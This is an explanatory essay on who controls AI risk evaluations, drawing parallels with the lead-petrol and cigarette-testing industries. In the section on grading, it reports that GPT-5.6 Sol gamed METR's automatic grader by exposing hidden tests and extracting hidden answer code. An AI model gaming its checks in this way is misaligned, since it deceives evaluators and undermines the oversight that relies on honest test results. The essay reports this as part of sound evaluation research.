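# Who controls the measurement of AI risk, and how other industries' products came to be tested independently

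## Who measures AI risk today, and what does control of a measurement consist of?

AI risk measurement means testing AI models and their safeguards to find out what harm the models could do. Governments, customers and investors rely on the results because they have few other ways to judge a model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) describes test scores as stand-ins for capabilities that consumers cannot assess directly. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run most of the published tests themselves. Outside organisations run others, usually with the company's permission.

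Makers of lead products, cigarettes, cars, drugs, asbestos, chemicals and nuclear reactors have also, at various times, owned the instruments, data or research that other people used to judge their products. Some of them concealed or distorted evidence. But a company can influence a measurement without falsifying data, because every measurement involves choices. Somebody has to decide what to measure, pick the specimen, build the instrument, set the procedure, collect and analyse the raw data, and publish the results. These steps form the measurement chain. At most steps, a competent and honest person could choose in more than one way, so whoever controls even one step can change the result while everything in the final report stays true.

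According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private bodies that would check AI companies' safety practices, the companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. The paper attributes this control to the privileged information the companies hold.

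### One test, link by link

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. One of the best known tests whether a model can finish long software tasks unaided. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long o3 worked on them, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

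One choice in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was to measure software work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) acknowledged that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer are 40 to 100 times shorter. The same note puts one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An AI company could cite the software figure to look powerful or the coffee figure to look harmless.

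Epoch AI, a research organisation, has found a contrast of this kind in its own tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of AI capabilities. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things, and whoever chooses what to measure does much to shape the result.

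Control of a measurement also includes choosing which version of the model is tested. A company saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may add filters to the released version that the others lack. OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, providing the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) reports that it could send inputs to both and read their outputs, including the model's raw written reasoning. For Claude Mythos Preview, another company's model, METR's published horizon comes from an early checkpoint, which may not behave like the version that customers later received. METR discloses this by labeling the entry "early", but only the developer can say how far the two versions differ.

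The company often decides whether an outside test happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' written safety policies, quotes OpenAI's promise to work with third parties if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The reviewers scored this promise 25% on their criterion for outside replication. METR's own capacity also limits which models are measured. Its list of horizons has no entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers that the list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

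METR uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. It contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and nearly all the difficulty in building it is in measuring how long each task takes a human. METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks this produced no usable time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If every human time were half as long, every model's time horizon would also be half as long, even though the models' performance had not changed. METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert needs, because the people it hired lacked the background that someone doing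 the job would have.

To work on a long task, a model needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results of each action back to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators first try the model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the units in which developers count the text a model reads and writes. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

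A clumsy scaffold or a small token budget makes a model look weaker than it is. METR checks for this, but a less careful tester might not, and a company that wants to avoid crossing one of its own danger thresholds has little reason to correct an underestimate. Companies can also benefit from results that make a model look more capable. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used "somewhat scary capability results" to their own advantage. Company-run tests therefore don't necessarily err on the low side.

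With GPT-5.6 Sol, the link that mattered most was the grading. An automatic program scores each run, and the model often got past it by breaking the rules. In some tasks it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more of this than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. It then had to decide what a rule-breaking success was worth, and it worked out the horizon three ways from the same runs:

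| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Each treatment has some justification. A model that cheats has not done the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly, and cheating is itself a sort of skill. METR published all three numbers and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. If OpenAI had run the same test and published only one of the three in its own announcement, the number would still have been accurate.

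After grading comes the statistics. For each model METR fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α reflects the strength of the model and β how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39 and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter. If β were 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% one. Someone planning to rely on the model would surely want the 80% figure, or a stricter one, but the 50% figure is the one that made the measure famous.

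METR also chose which curve to fit to its data. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore achieved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's. METR has tested its own assumptions too, estimating in a March note (METR 2026) that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Nguyen and Fithian could refit the data because METR publishes its data and code online. Outsiders can't do this for a test whose raw data stay inside a company.

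Judging risk from a time horizon in hours also requires a threshold, and in this case OpenAI set it. METR compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which dangers call for which safeguards, and concluded that the model did not meet it. Because the time horizon was unusable, METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks.

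Something similar happened that month with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, could not find an upper bound to its abilities, and relied in part on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. When models become too capable for outside evaluators' tests, the evaluators generally seem to have to rely on what the company knows. METR's tests were by then barely adequate, since it regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

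METR has since rebuilt the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new version in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and reported that the capabilities it tests are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Grading by staff opinion avoids the problem of hidden answer files but makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

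The last part of controlling a measurement is controlling its publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. METR says it changed no conclusion as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR also tells readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. OpenAI also writes the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and chooses which outside findings to feature in it.

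In this case, METR controlled the tasks, the grading and the statistics, while OpenAI controlled the model being tested, the pass mark, part of the deciding evidence and the final approval. The result changed most at a step METR controlled, and the public knows about that change only because METR chose to disclose it.

### How the work divides

METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, describes such work as a way to confirm evaluations or claims and complement internal safety work. Confirming a claim is a narrow job, because the company still decides what to claim.

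*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, provides the best count of who evaluates AI models. The researchers listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traced each one to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 from outside, or a little over two per card. Different companies use the same few outside evaluators, and some developers help fund the evaluators that test their models. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

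The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the 68% is a share of the tests that companies chose to mention. It leaves out any internal tests that never reach a system card and any outside tests that a company commissioned but did not disclose. It also gives a two-week exercise and a quick benchmark run the same weight. The figure is good evidence that companies disclose little outside testing, but much weaker evidence about how much testing they do in total.

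*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers harms that the debate about dangerous capabilities tends to leave out. It examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources (211 entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers and 20 from both). Each source was scored on how much detail it gave about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A zero meant that the source reported nothing on a subject, and a three meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand what the evaluators had done and put it in context.

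Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Among the large companies in the sample, Google's release reports averaged 1.30, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. Developers' reporting on environmental cost fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One person who worked for a developer told the researchers that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "just don't report anything".

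The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the difference in diligence between developers and outside researchers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for the subjects being scored and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was included because it reported on bias in detail, while developers' reports were included whether or not they mentioned it. The scores also measure how much a source discloses, not how good the testing was. Some of the study's researchers disclosed that they had contributed to models or evaluations it covered.

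Another finding from the same work seems more reliable. Outsiders can test a released model for bias or harmful content by using it, but they cannot work out from its answers how much electricity the training took or what the content moderators earned. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties could supply little of the missing information.

Readers of an evaluation often cannot tell who controlled which part of it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for what access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Reporting has since improved in places, as in METR's note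 about OpenAI's right of approval.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the outside bodies as a small number of specialised private evaluators, many of which focus on particular risks, and a small number of government agencies. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Apollo Research tests models for deception, such as hiding their aims from the people who run them. Transluce builds software for examining how models behave and why. SecureBio works on whether AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and researches their risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce.

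### Access, tools, and money and staff

These bodies depend on the AI companies in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

One part of controlling a measurement is controlling access to the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anybody can download. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a closed model that is not yet on sale. Even evaluators with permission usually get only partial access. Most third-party evaluators have had no access to a company's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and companies use their newest models first in those systems.

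An evaluator with perfect access could still depend on the companies for tools. The scaffolds METR can choose from include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sent a guide for outside assessors on how to set up Codex. METR also uses language models to help flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated. If one of these tools misses a problem, the company's own testers and the outside evaluator may well both miss it, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

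Finally, evaluators depend on AI companies for money and staff. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy services from them. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free tokens from them. Staff are harder to separate than funding, because the companies and the evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists. The paper that introduced the time horizon lists one researcher's affiliation as Anthropic, though the researcher did the work at METR.

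## How did the lead industry become the only authority on lead poisoning?

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that oil companies once added to petrol to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Researchers at General Motors discovered its effect in Dayton, Ohio, in December 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont became partners in a new firm, the Ethyl Corporation, to sell it. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, but nobody knew how much lead from the petrol would reach people in the street, or what small doses would do over many years.

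The US Public Health Service had an early chance to investigate the danger itself. In October 1922 a chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned it of "a serious menace to the public health". *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses government files to trace what happened next. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who led the Service, asked DuPont about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the question had received serious thought but "no actual experimental data has been taken".

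General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to send manuscripts to General Motors for "comment and criticism", and two months later the Ethyl Corporation had the wording changed to "comment, criticism, and approval". This gave Ethyl a veto over a government study of its own product, a broader power than OpenAI held over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

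In late October 1924, five workers died within five days at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey. Another 35, out of a workforce of 49, had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings from animal tests that cleared the fuel. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, noted that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* then supported the claim of "complete safety" for the public. Its writer, Emery Hayhurst, was secretly a consultant to the fuel's makers. The journal in effect apologised sixty years later (Rosner 2026).

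### The 1925 conference

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. Ethyl suspended sales that month. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from the University of Cincinnati, spoke for the companies. General Motors had hired him a year earlier to investigate the factory poisonings. He promised that the companies would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "that an actual hazard exists". Until then, he said, nobody should throw out such a useful product "on the basis of opinion".

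Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from the study they had paid for at the Bureau of Mines. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on the historian Alan Loeb to explain why the companies could hardly lose. If leaded petrol was harmless, they had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proof would take decades, during which the public would bear the damage. A doctor who had treated survivors of the New Jersey disaster proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that leaded petrol would stay off the market until somebody had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. The conference did not adopt this proposal.

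The critics did win a study paid for entirely with public money. A committee of university scientists had 252 men examined in Dayton and Cincinnati, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, others who did not, and factory workers exposed to lead dust. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. But even this study relied on company data to estimate how much lead the public would breathe. One member used a test by Ethyl in which 70% of the lead did not appear in the exhaust. Ethyl concluded that the missing lead must have stayed in the engine. Kovarik points out that the engine had run for only 1,000 hours. When independent researchers measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the estimate implied.

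The committee knew that seven months was too short. It warned that lead building up slowly in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Kehoe argued that the work should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", and the Public Health Service took his advice. This was probably the most important decision, because afterwards only the makers kept measuring.

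### Kehoe's argument

The lead industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid its director, Kehoe, all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. In a letter to the university's president, he described the laboratory as "the only source of new information on this subject", which was close to true. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimated that virtually all American funding for lead research came from industry for the next 50 years, and that Kehoe received most of it.

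Kehoe had measurements to support each part of his argument: people absorb lead naturally, the body can cope with it, it does no harm below a certain threshold, and the public's exposure was far below that threshold.

To show that lead was natural in the human body, Kehoe compared men at the Dayton plant who handled tetraethyl lead with men there who did not. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he called it normal. When critics objected that the second group was contaminated, he went to a village outside Mexico City and tested the people and their food, soil, water and dishes. He found lead there too. In *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (1960), he still called lead's presence in human tissue "inevitable".

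To show that the body could cope with lead, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of it for months and sometimes years. Most eventually excreted about as much as they took in. He set the threshold for poisoning at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, reporting that he had found no cases below that level, even in infants. From experiments in a sealed chamber, he put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s held somewhat more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, so the public seemed to be in no danger.

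If ordinary levels of lead are natural, there is little reason to look for harm at those levels, so research can start with people who are visibly ill. Kehoe counted people as poisoned only when a doctor could diagnose them, so his threshold marked the point at which symptoms became obvious. It could not show whether smaller amounts did subtler damage.

Anyone who disagreed had to produce data, and Kehoe's laboratory had decades of it while his critics had almost none. In 1943 Randolph Byers found behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it. Kovarik reports that the work did not continue. Tobacco companies later made similar demands for proof.

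### Why high lead looked normal

Kehoe's comparison groups had also been exposed to lead. The Dayton men worked in a plant that made tetraethyl lead, and the Mexican villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had measured the lead in the pottery himself, but argued that it added little to the villagers' lead intake.

His laboratory was contaminated as well. Needleman explains that lead in the chemicals, the instruments and the air raised every reading. Suppose contamination adds 20 units to each sample. A sample that contains 1 unit reads 21, and one that contains 10 reads 30, so a tenfold difference looks like one of about 40%. Repeating the test does not help, because the same error recurs. A second laboratory using similar chemicals would have confirmed the result.

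Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), noticed lead contamination while trying to work out the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so he needed to measure very small amounts of lead in rock, but he kept finding far too much. He built a room with filtered air, made everyone in it wear gowns and masks, and removed the lead from his water and chemicals. He distrusted commercial chemicals and redistilled them himself (Smith, 2015, *Getting the lead out*). He eventually measured lead in ancient mummies, tuna from the deep Pacific and old layers of Greenland ice, which were much less contaminated than Kehoe's samples.

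In 1965 he published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. He could not yet measure natural lead in people directly, so he inferred it from the amounts of other metals, such as barium and strontium, in the body and its surroundings. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary that the institute's magazine printed that October, gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbs:

| Source | Natural conditions (micrograms a day) | United States in the 1960s (micrograms a day) |
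| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco, 1½ packs a day | none | 10 |

A city dweller who did not smoke absorbed 31 micrograms of lead a day instead of about 1. Patterson estimated that people's bodies contained about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Average blood contained 0.25 parts per million, and doctors recognised poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8, only about two to three times as much.

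Patterson had firmer evidence of where the lead came from. Lead atoms come in several weights, called isotopes, in proportions that vary with the source. He and two colleagues found the same proportions in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow from a remote slope of Mount Lassen, but different ones in lead that had settled on the ocean floor in prehistoric times.

Patterson's work refuted the first step of Kehoe's argument, since a typical level of lead was not necessarily a natural one. It did not prove that anyone was ill. Patterson suspected that harm rose continuously with the dose, but he had no evidence from patients. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended publication so that readers could see his faults.

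Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl offered him research money for results that would favour them, and he answered with a lecture predicting the end of their business. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him, and some Caltech trustees tried to get him fired. Needleman takes much of this from a letter Patterson wrote in 1992. The order of events does not prove that Ethyl caused the loss of the contracts or the attempt to fire him.

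The evidence about the committee seats is better. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a review of airborne lead from the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. The organisers left Patterson off the committee, and none of its members had worked on airborne lead. They asked a DuPont scientist to write the sections on lead additives and on disease in adults. Patterson got a seat on the academy's next lead committee, which reported in 1980, and added a dissenting chapter.

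### Teeth and blood

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist who later wrote the history cited above, looked for harm in children whom no doctor had diagnosed with lead poisoning. Blood tests don't reliably show exposure from years earlier, so he and his colleagues collected schoolchildren's shed baby teeth and measured the lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compared 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group did worse on an intelligence test and on measures of attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables explained the gap. Teachers rated all 2,146 children whose teeth the researchers had analysed, and reported more behaviour problems at higher lead levels.

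In a study of this kind, some other difference between the groups could explain the result, but the steady rise with dose makes that less likely. Public money paid for the study. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, and in 1991 a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a misconduct inquiry. Kovarik reports that reviewers upheld Needleman's work both times.

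The government also began to measure lead in ordinary people's blood. Its second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey covered 27,801 people between 1976 and 1980, and LEAD Action News reports that the Center for Disease Control tested the blood of 9,933 of them for lead. Joseph Annest and colleagues published the results in 1983. Lead in petrol had fallen by 50% and lead in blood by 37%, according to a summary by the Cry Wolf Project (1983). Less lead in food and paint may explain part of the drop in blood lead. But in *Relation of pediatric blood lead levels to lead in gasoline*, Billick, Curran and Shier (1980) had already found that children's blood lead rose and fell with petrol lead in New York City from 1970 to 1976, across all ages.

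### Measurement or catalytic converters?

Leaded petrol might have disappeared from American roads without any of these studies. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases, and carmakers met this requirement with the catalytic converter. Lead ruins the converter's platinum surfaces, so from 1975 most new cars needed unleaded petrol. General Motors had introduced leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol for its new cars.

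*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes two EPA rules. One guaranteed unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters. The other, a health rule that Bridbord and Hanson drafted, reduced lead in the petrol that older cars burned. Opponents said the health rule was unnecessary because the older cars would wear out anyway.

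The EPA based its 1973 rule mainly on evidence that lead in dirt and dust was reaching children, including government research around a smelter in El Paso. The tooth study and the blood survey came later. The agency avoided relying on Patterson's findings, partly because they were hard to connect to a particular amount of lead per gallon. The law also helped the EPA, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that it could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. This was close to the reverse of the standard Kehoe had won in 1925.

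Measurement seems to have made its biggest difference in the 1980s. In 1985, ten years after converters arrived, 40% of petrol sold was still leaded. Between July 1985 and January 1986 the EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, a reduction that converters did not require. Bridbord and Hanson credit Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, with the work behind the final removal of lead, which drew on the blood survey. Converters would probably have ended leaded petrol in America eventually, and the health data brought that forward by years. The health case also gave countries whose cars had no converters a reason to act.

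The phase-out also gave researchers a comparison group with little lead, which they had lacked since Dayton. Bridbord and Hanson note that before the phase-out, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so nobody could study the effects of lower levels. In 1965 the average American had about 25, the level that most experts then considered natural. The average for children aged one to five fell from 15.2 in the 1976 to 1980 survey to 0.83 in 2011 to 2016, according to Quest Diagnostics' *Childhood blood lead levels have declined by 95%*.

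## What happens when products are designed around the official test?

The lead industry could mislead the public for decades partly because almost nobody else was measuring. By contrast, a US government laboratory tested American cigarettes from 1967. It used a published procedure and reported the results to Congress, and it seems to have done so honestly. But the figures were a poor guide to how much tar a smoker would inhale, because manufacturers knew the procedure and could design cigarettes that did well in it. Volkswagen later went further with diesel cars that could detect the official test and run differently during it.

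### The smoking machine

In the 1950s cigarette makers advertised tar figures but measured them in different ways, so nobody could compare brands. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, persuaded them to stop in 1960. It changed its mind in 1966, after the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and the Public Health Service had come to believe that less tar probably meant less harm. According to Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, the FTC then let makers advertise tar and nicotine figures again if they used a standard procedure, the Cambridge Filter Method, and claimed no health benefit. It also set up a laboratory to run the tests itself.

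The procedure used a smoking machine that took one 35-millilitre puff, lasting two seconds, every minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, as the FTC later explained in the Federal Register (2008). Researchers at the American Tobacco Company had devised the protocol in 1936, according to *Tar levels in cigarettes fifteen times higher than legal limits* (2023), an article by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group. The settings were therefore not based on observations of smokers in the 1960s.

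A cigarette maker can lower the machine's reading with a better filter, or with paper that burns faster and allows fewer puffs. It can also punch a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that dilutes the smoke when the machine draws on the cigarette. If air makes up half of each puff, the machine collects only about half as much smoke from the same tobacco.

People get more smoke from such a cigarette than the machine does. The holes are often where a smoker's fingers or lips go, so the smoker covers some without noticing. An addicted smoker also wants a certain quantity of nicotine and will take more puffs and inhale more deeply to get it, Reinskje Talhout explains in *How are TNCO values determined?*, a video by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. Researchers call this compensation, and it brings in tar along with the nicotine.

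The FTC knew from the start that its machine did not smoke like a person. "No two human smokers smoke in the same way," it wrote in 1967. It defended the figures as a means of comparison, on the grounds that someone would take in half as much tar from a 10-milligram cigarette as from a 20-milligram one, provided they smoked both the same way. But smokers compensate, and the lower the rating, the harder they have to draw to get their nicotine.

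Machine readings of tar fell sharply. The average cigarette sold in 1954 yielded 37 milligrams, and by 1981 cigarettes with 15 milligrams or less had 56% of the American market. Makers called these low-tar cigarettes "light" or "ultra low", terms that the FTC never defined. The American Tobacco Company advertised that ten packs of its Carlton brand, rated at 1 milligram, would give a smoker less tar than one pack of some rival brands. The FTC charged the company with misusing the ratings, and it settled in 1995.

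Scientists can measure how much nicotine smokers take in without a smoking machine, because the body turns nicotine into cotinine, which shows up in saliva. Jarvis, Boreham and colleagues used this method on a national sample of English smokers in 2001. They found that the nicotine people took in per cigarette was only weakly related to the yield printed on the pack. No tobacco company had to agree to the study or supply anything for it.

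### Why the FTC kept a test it knew was flawed

The FTC had several chances to change the procedure. In 1977 the cigarette maker Lorillard pointed out that the machine's holder covered some of the ventilation holes on certain brands. It asked for a shallower holder that would leave them open, which would have lowered the readings further. The FTC asked for comments, including on whether smokers also covered the holes, but nobody answered that question. The FTC kept the procedure as it was, partly because a change would break continuity with earlier results.

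Four years later, Brown & Williamson introduced Barclay, a cigarette with air channels in its filter instead of holes. The FTC's laboratory rated it at 1 milligram. Competitors complained that the channels stayed open in the machine but were closed by smokers' lips. The FTC agreed, withdrew the rating and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 milligrams. When Brown & Williamson kept advertising 1 milligram, the FTC took it to court, where the company argued that the whole rating system was "so flawed that it is itself deceptive". The argument was self-interested but largely right. Competitors' ventilated cigarettes also had lower readings in the machine, and they complained only that Barclay's dropped more. Rivals have good reason to expose a company that gains an unfair advantage from a test, but much less reason to expose a weakness that benefits them all.

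The Barclay case led the FTC to ask in 1983 whether it should act on compensation. The American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society recommended research into what smokers actually took in. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands replied that compensation had no bearing on the test, and Lorillard replied that the data were very limited. But tobacco companies had their own data. In a statement published with the 2008 notice, FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz cited research from decades earlier that the companies never gave to the FTC, which indicated that lower ratings did not reduce smoke intake. The French campaign group reports that Philip Morris had its own test in the 1970s that recorded three times as much tar as the official one.

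The FTC also had a legitimate reason to hesitate before scrapping the ratings without a replacement. Lung cancer deaths had fallen somewhat, and epidemiologists at the time thought lower tar might be the cause.

In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, chiefly to save money, and the Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory, which belonged to the industry's trade association, took over most of the testing. Moving the tests to an industry laboratory probably made little difference. The new laboratory used the same procedure and needed the FTC's approval for significant changes. An FTC contractor could inspect it without warning and checked its data from year to year. The ratings had already misled smokers for 20 years when the government ran the tests, and they continued to do so after the change.

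In 2001 a panel of scientists assembled by the National Cancer Institute concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health. The FTC withdrew its approval of the method in November 2008. Of the 36 comments on the proposal, 27 supported it. The four big American manufacturers all objected, and Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", as the advertising contest of the 1950s was known. Manufacturers could still print tar figures as long as they did not mislead anyone, but they could no longer suggest that the government endorsed the figures. Philip Morris had relied on that endorsement at the Supreme Court only months earlier, when it said that the FTC required the figures and had authorised words like "light". Neither claim was true. Congress banned such words on cigarettes in 2009.

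### Who writes the procedure

Most other countries used nearly the same settings, under standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's tobacco committee relied on drafts from CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies. According to internal documents that emerged from American lawsuits, a Philip Morris employee estimated in 1993 that people from the industry made up about 80% of the ISO committee, and advised doing the technical work in CORESTA and then getting ISO to endorse it. At the committee's 1995 meeting in South Africa, only seven of the 52 people present said they represented a national standards body.

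Another Philip Morris memo from 1993 shows how a company could gain from helping to change the test. The European Community had decided to limit tar to 15 milligrams a cigarette, and Marlboros sold there measured about 15.5. Countries used different test methods, and there were good reasons to merge them, since their results differed by about 10%. The company spent three years helping to merge them into a single ISO method, after which the same Marlboros measured about 14.5.

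In 2018 two Dutch public bodies, RIVM and the food and product safety authority, were preparing to leave two committees that advised on measuring cigarette smoke, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch health bodies pull out of tobacco-dominated monitoring groups* (2018). They thought tobacco firms had too much influence on the committees. Leaving a committee means giving up a vote, so it makes sense mainly if there is another measurement method to turn to.

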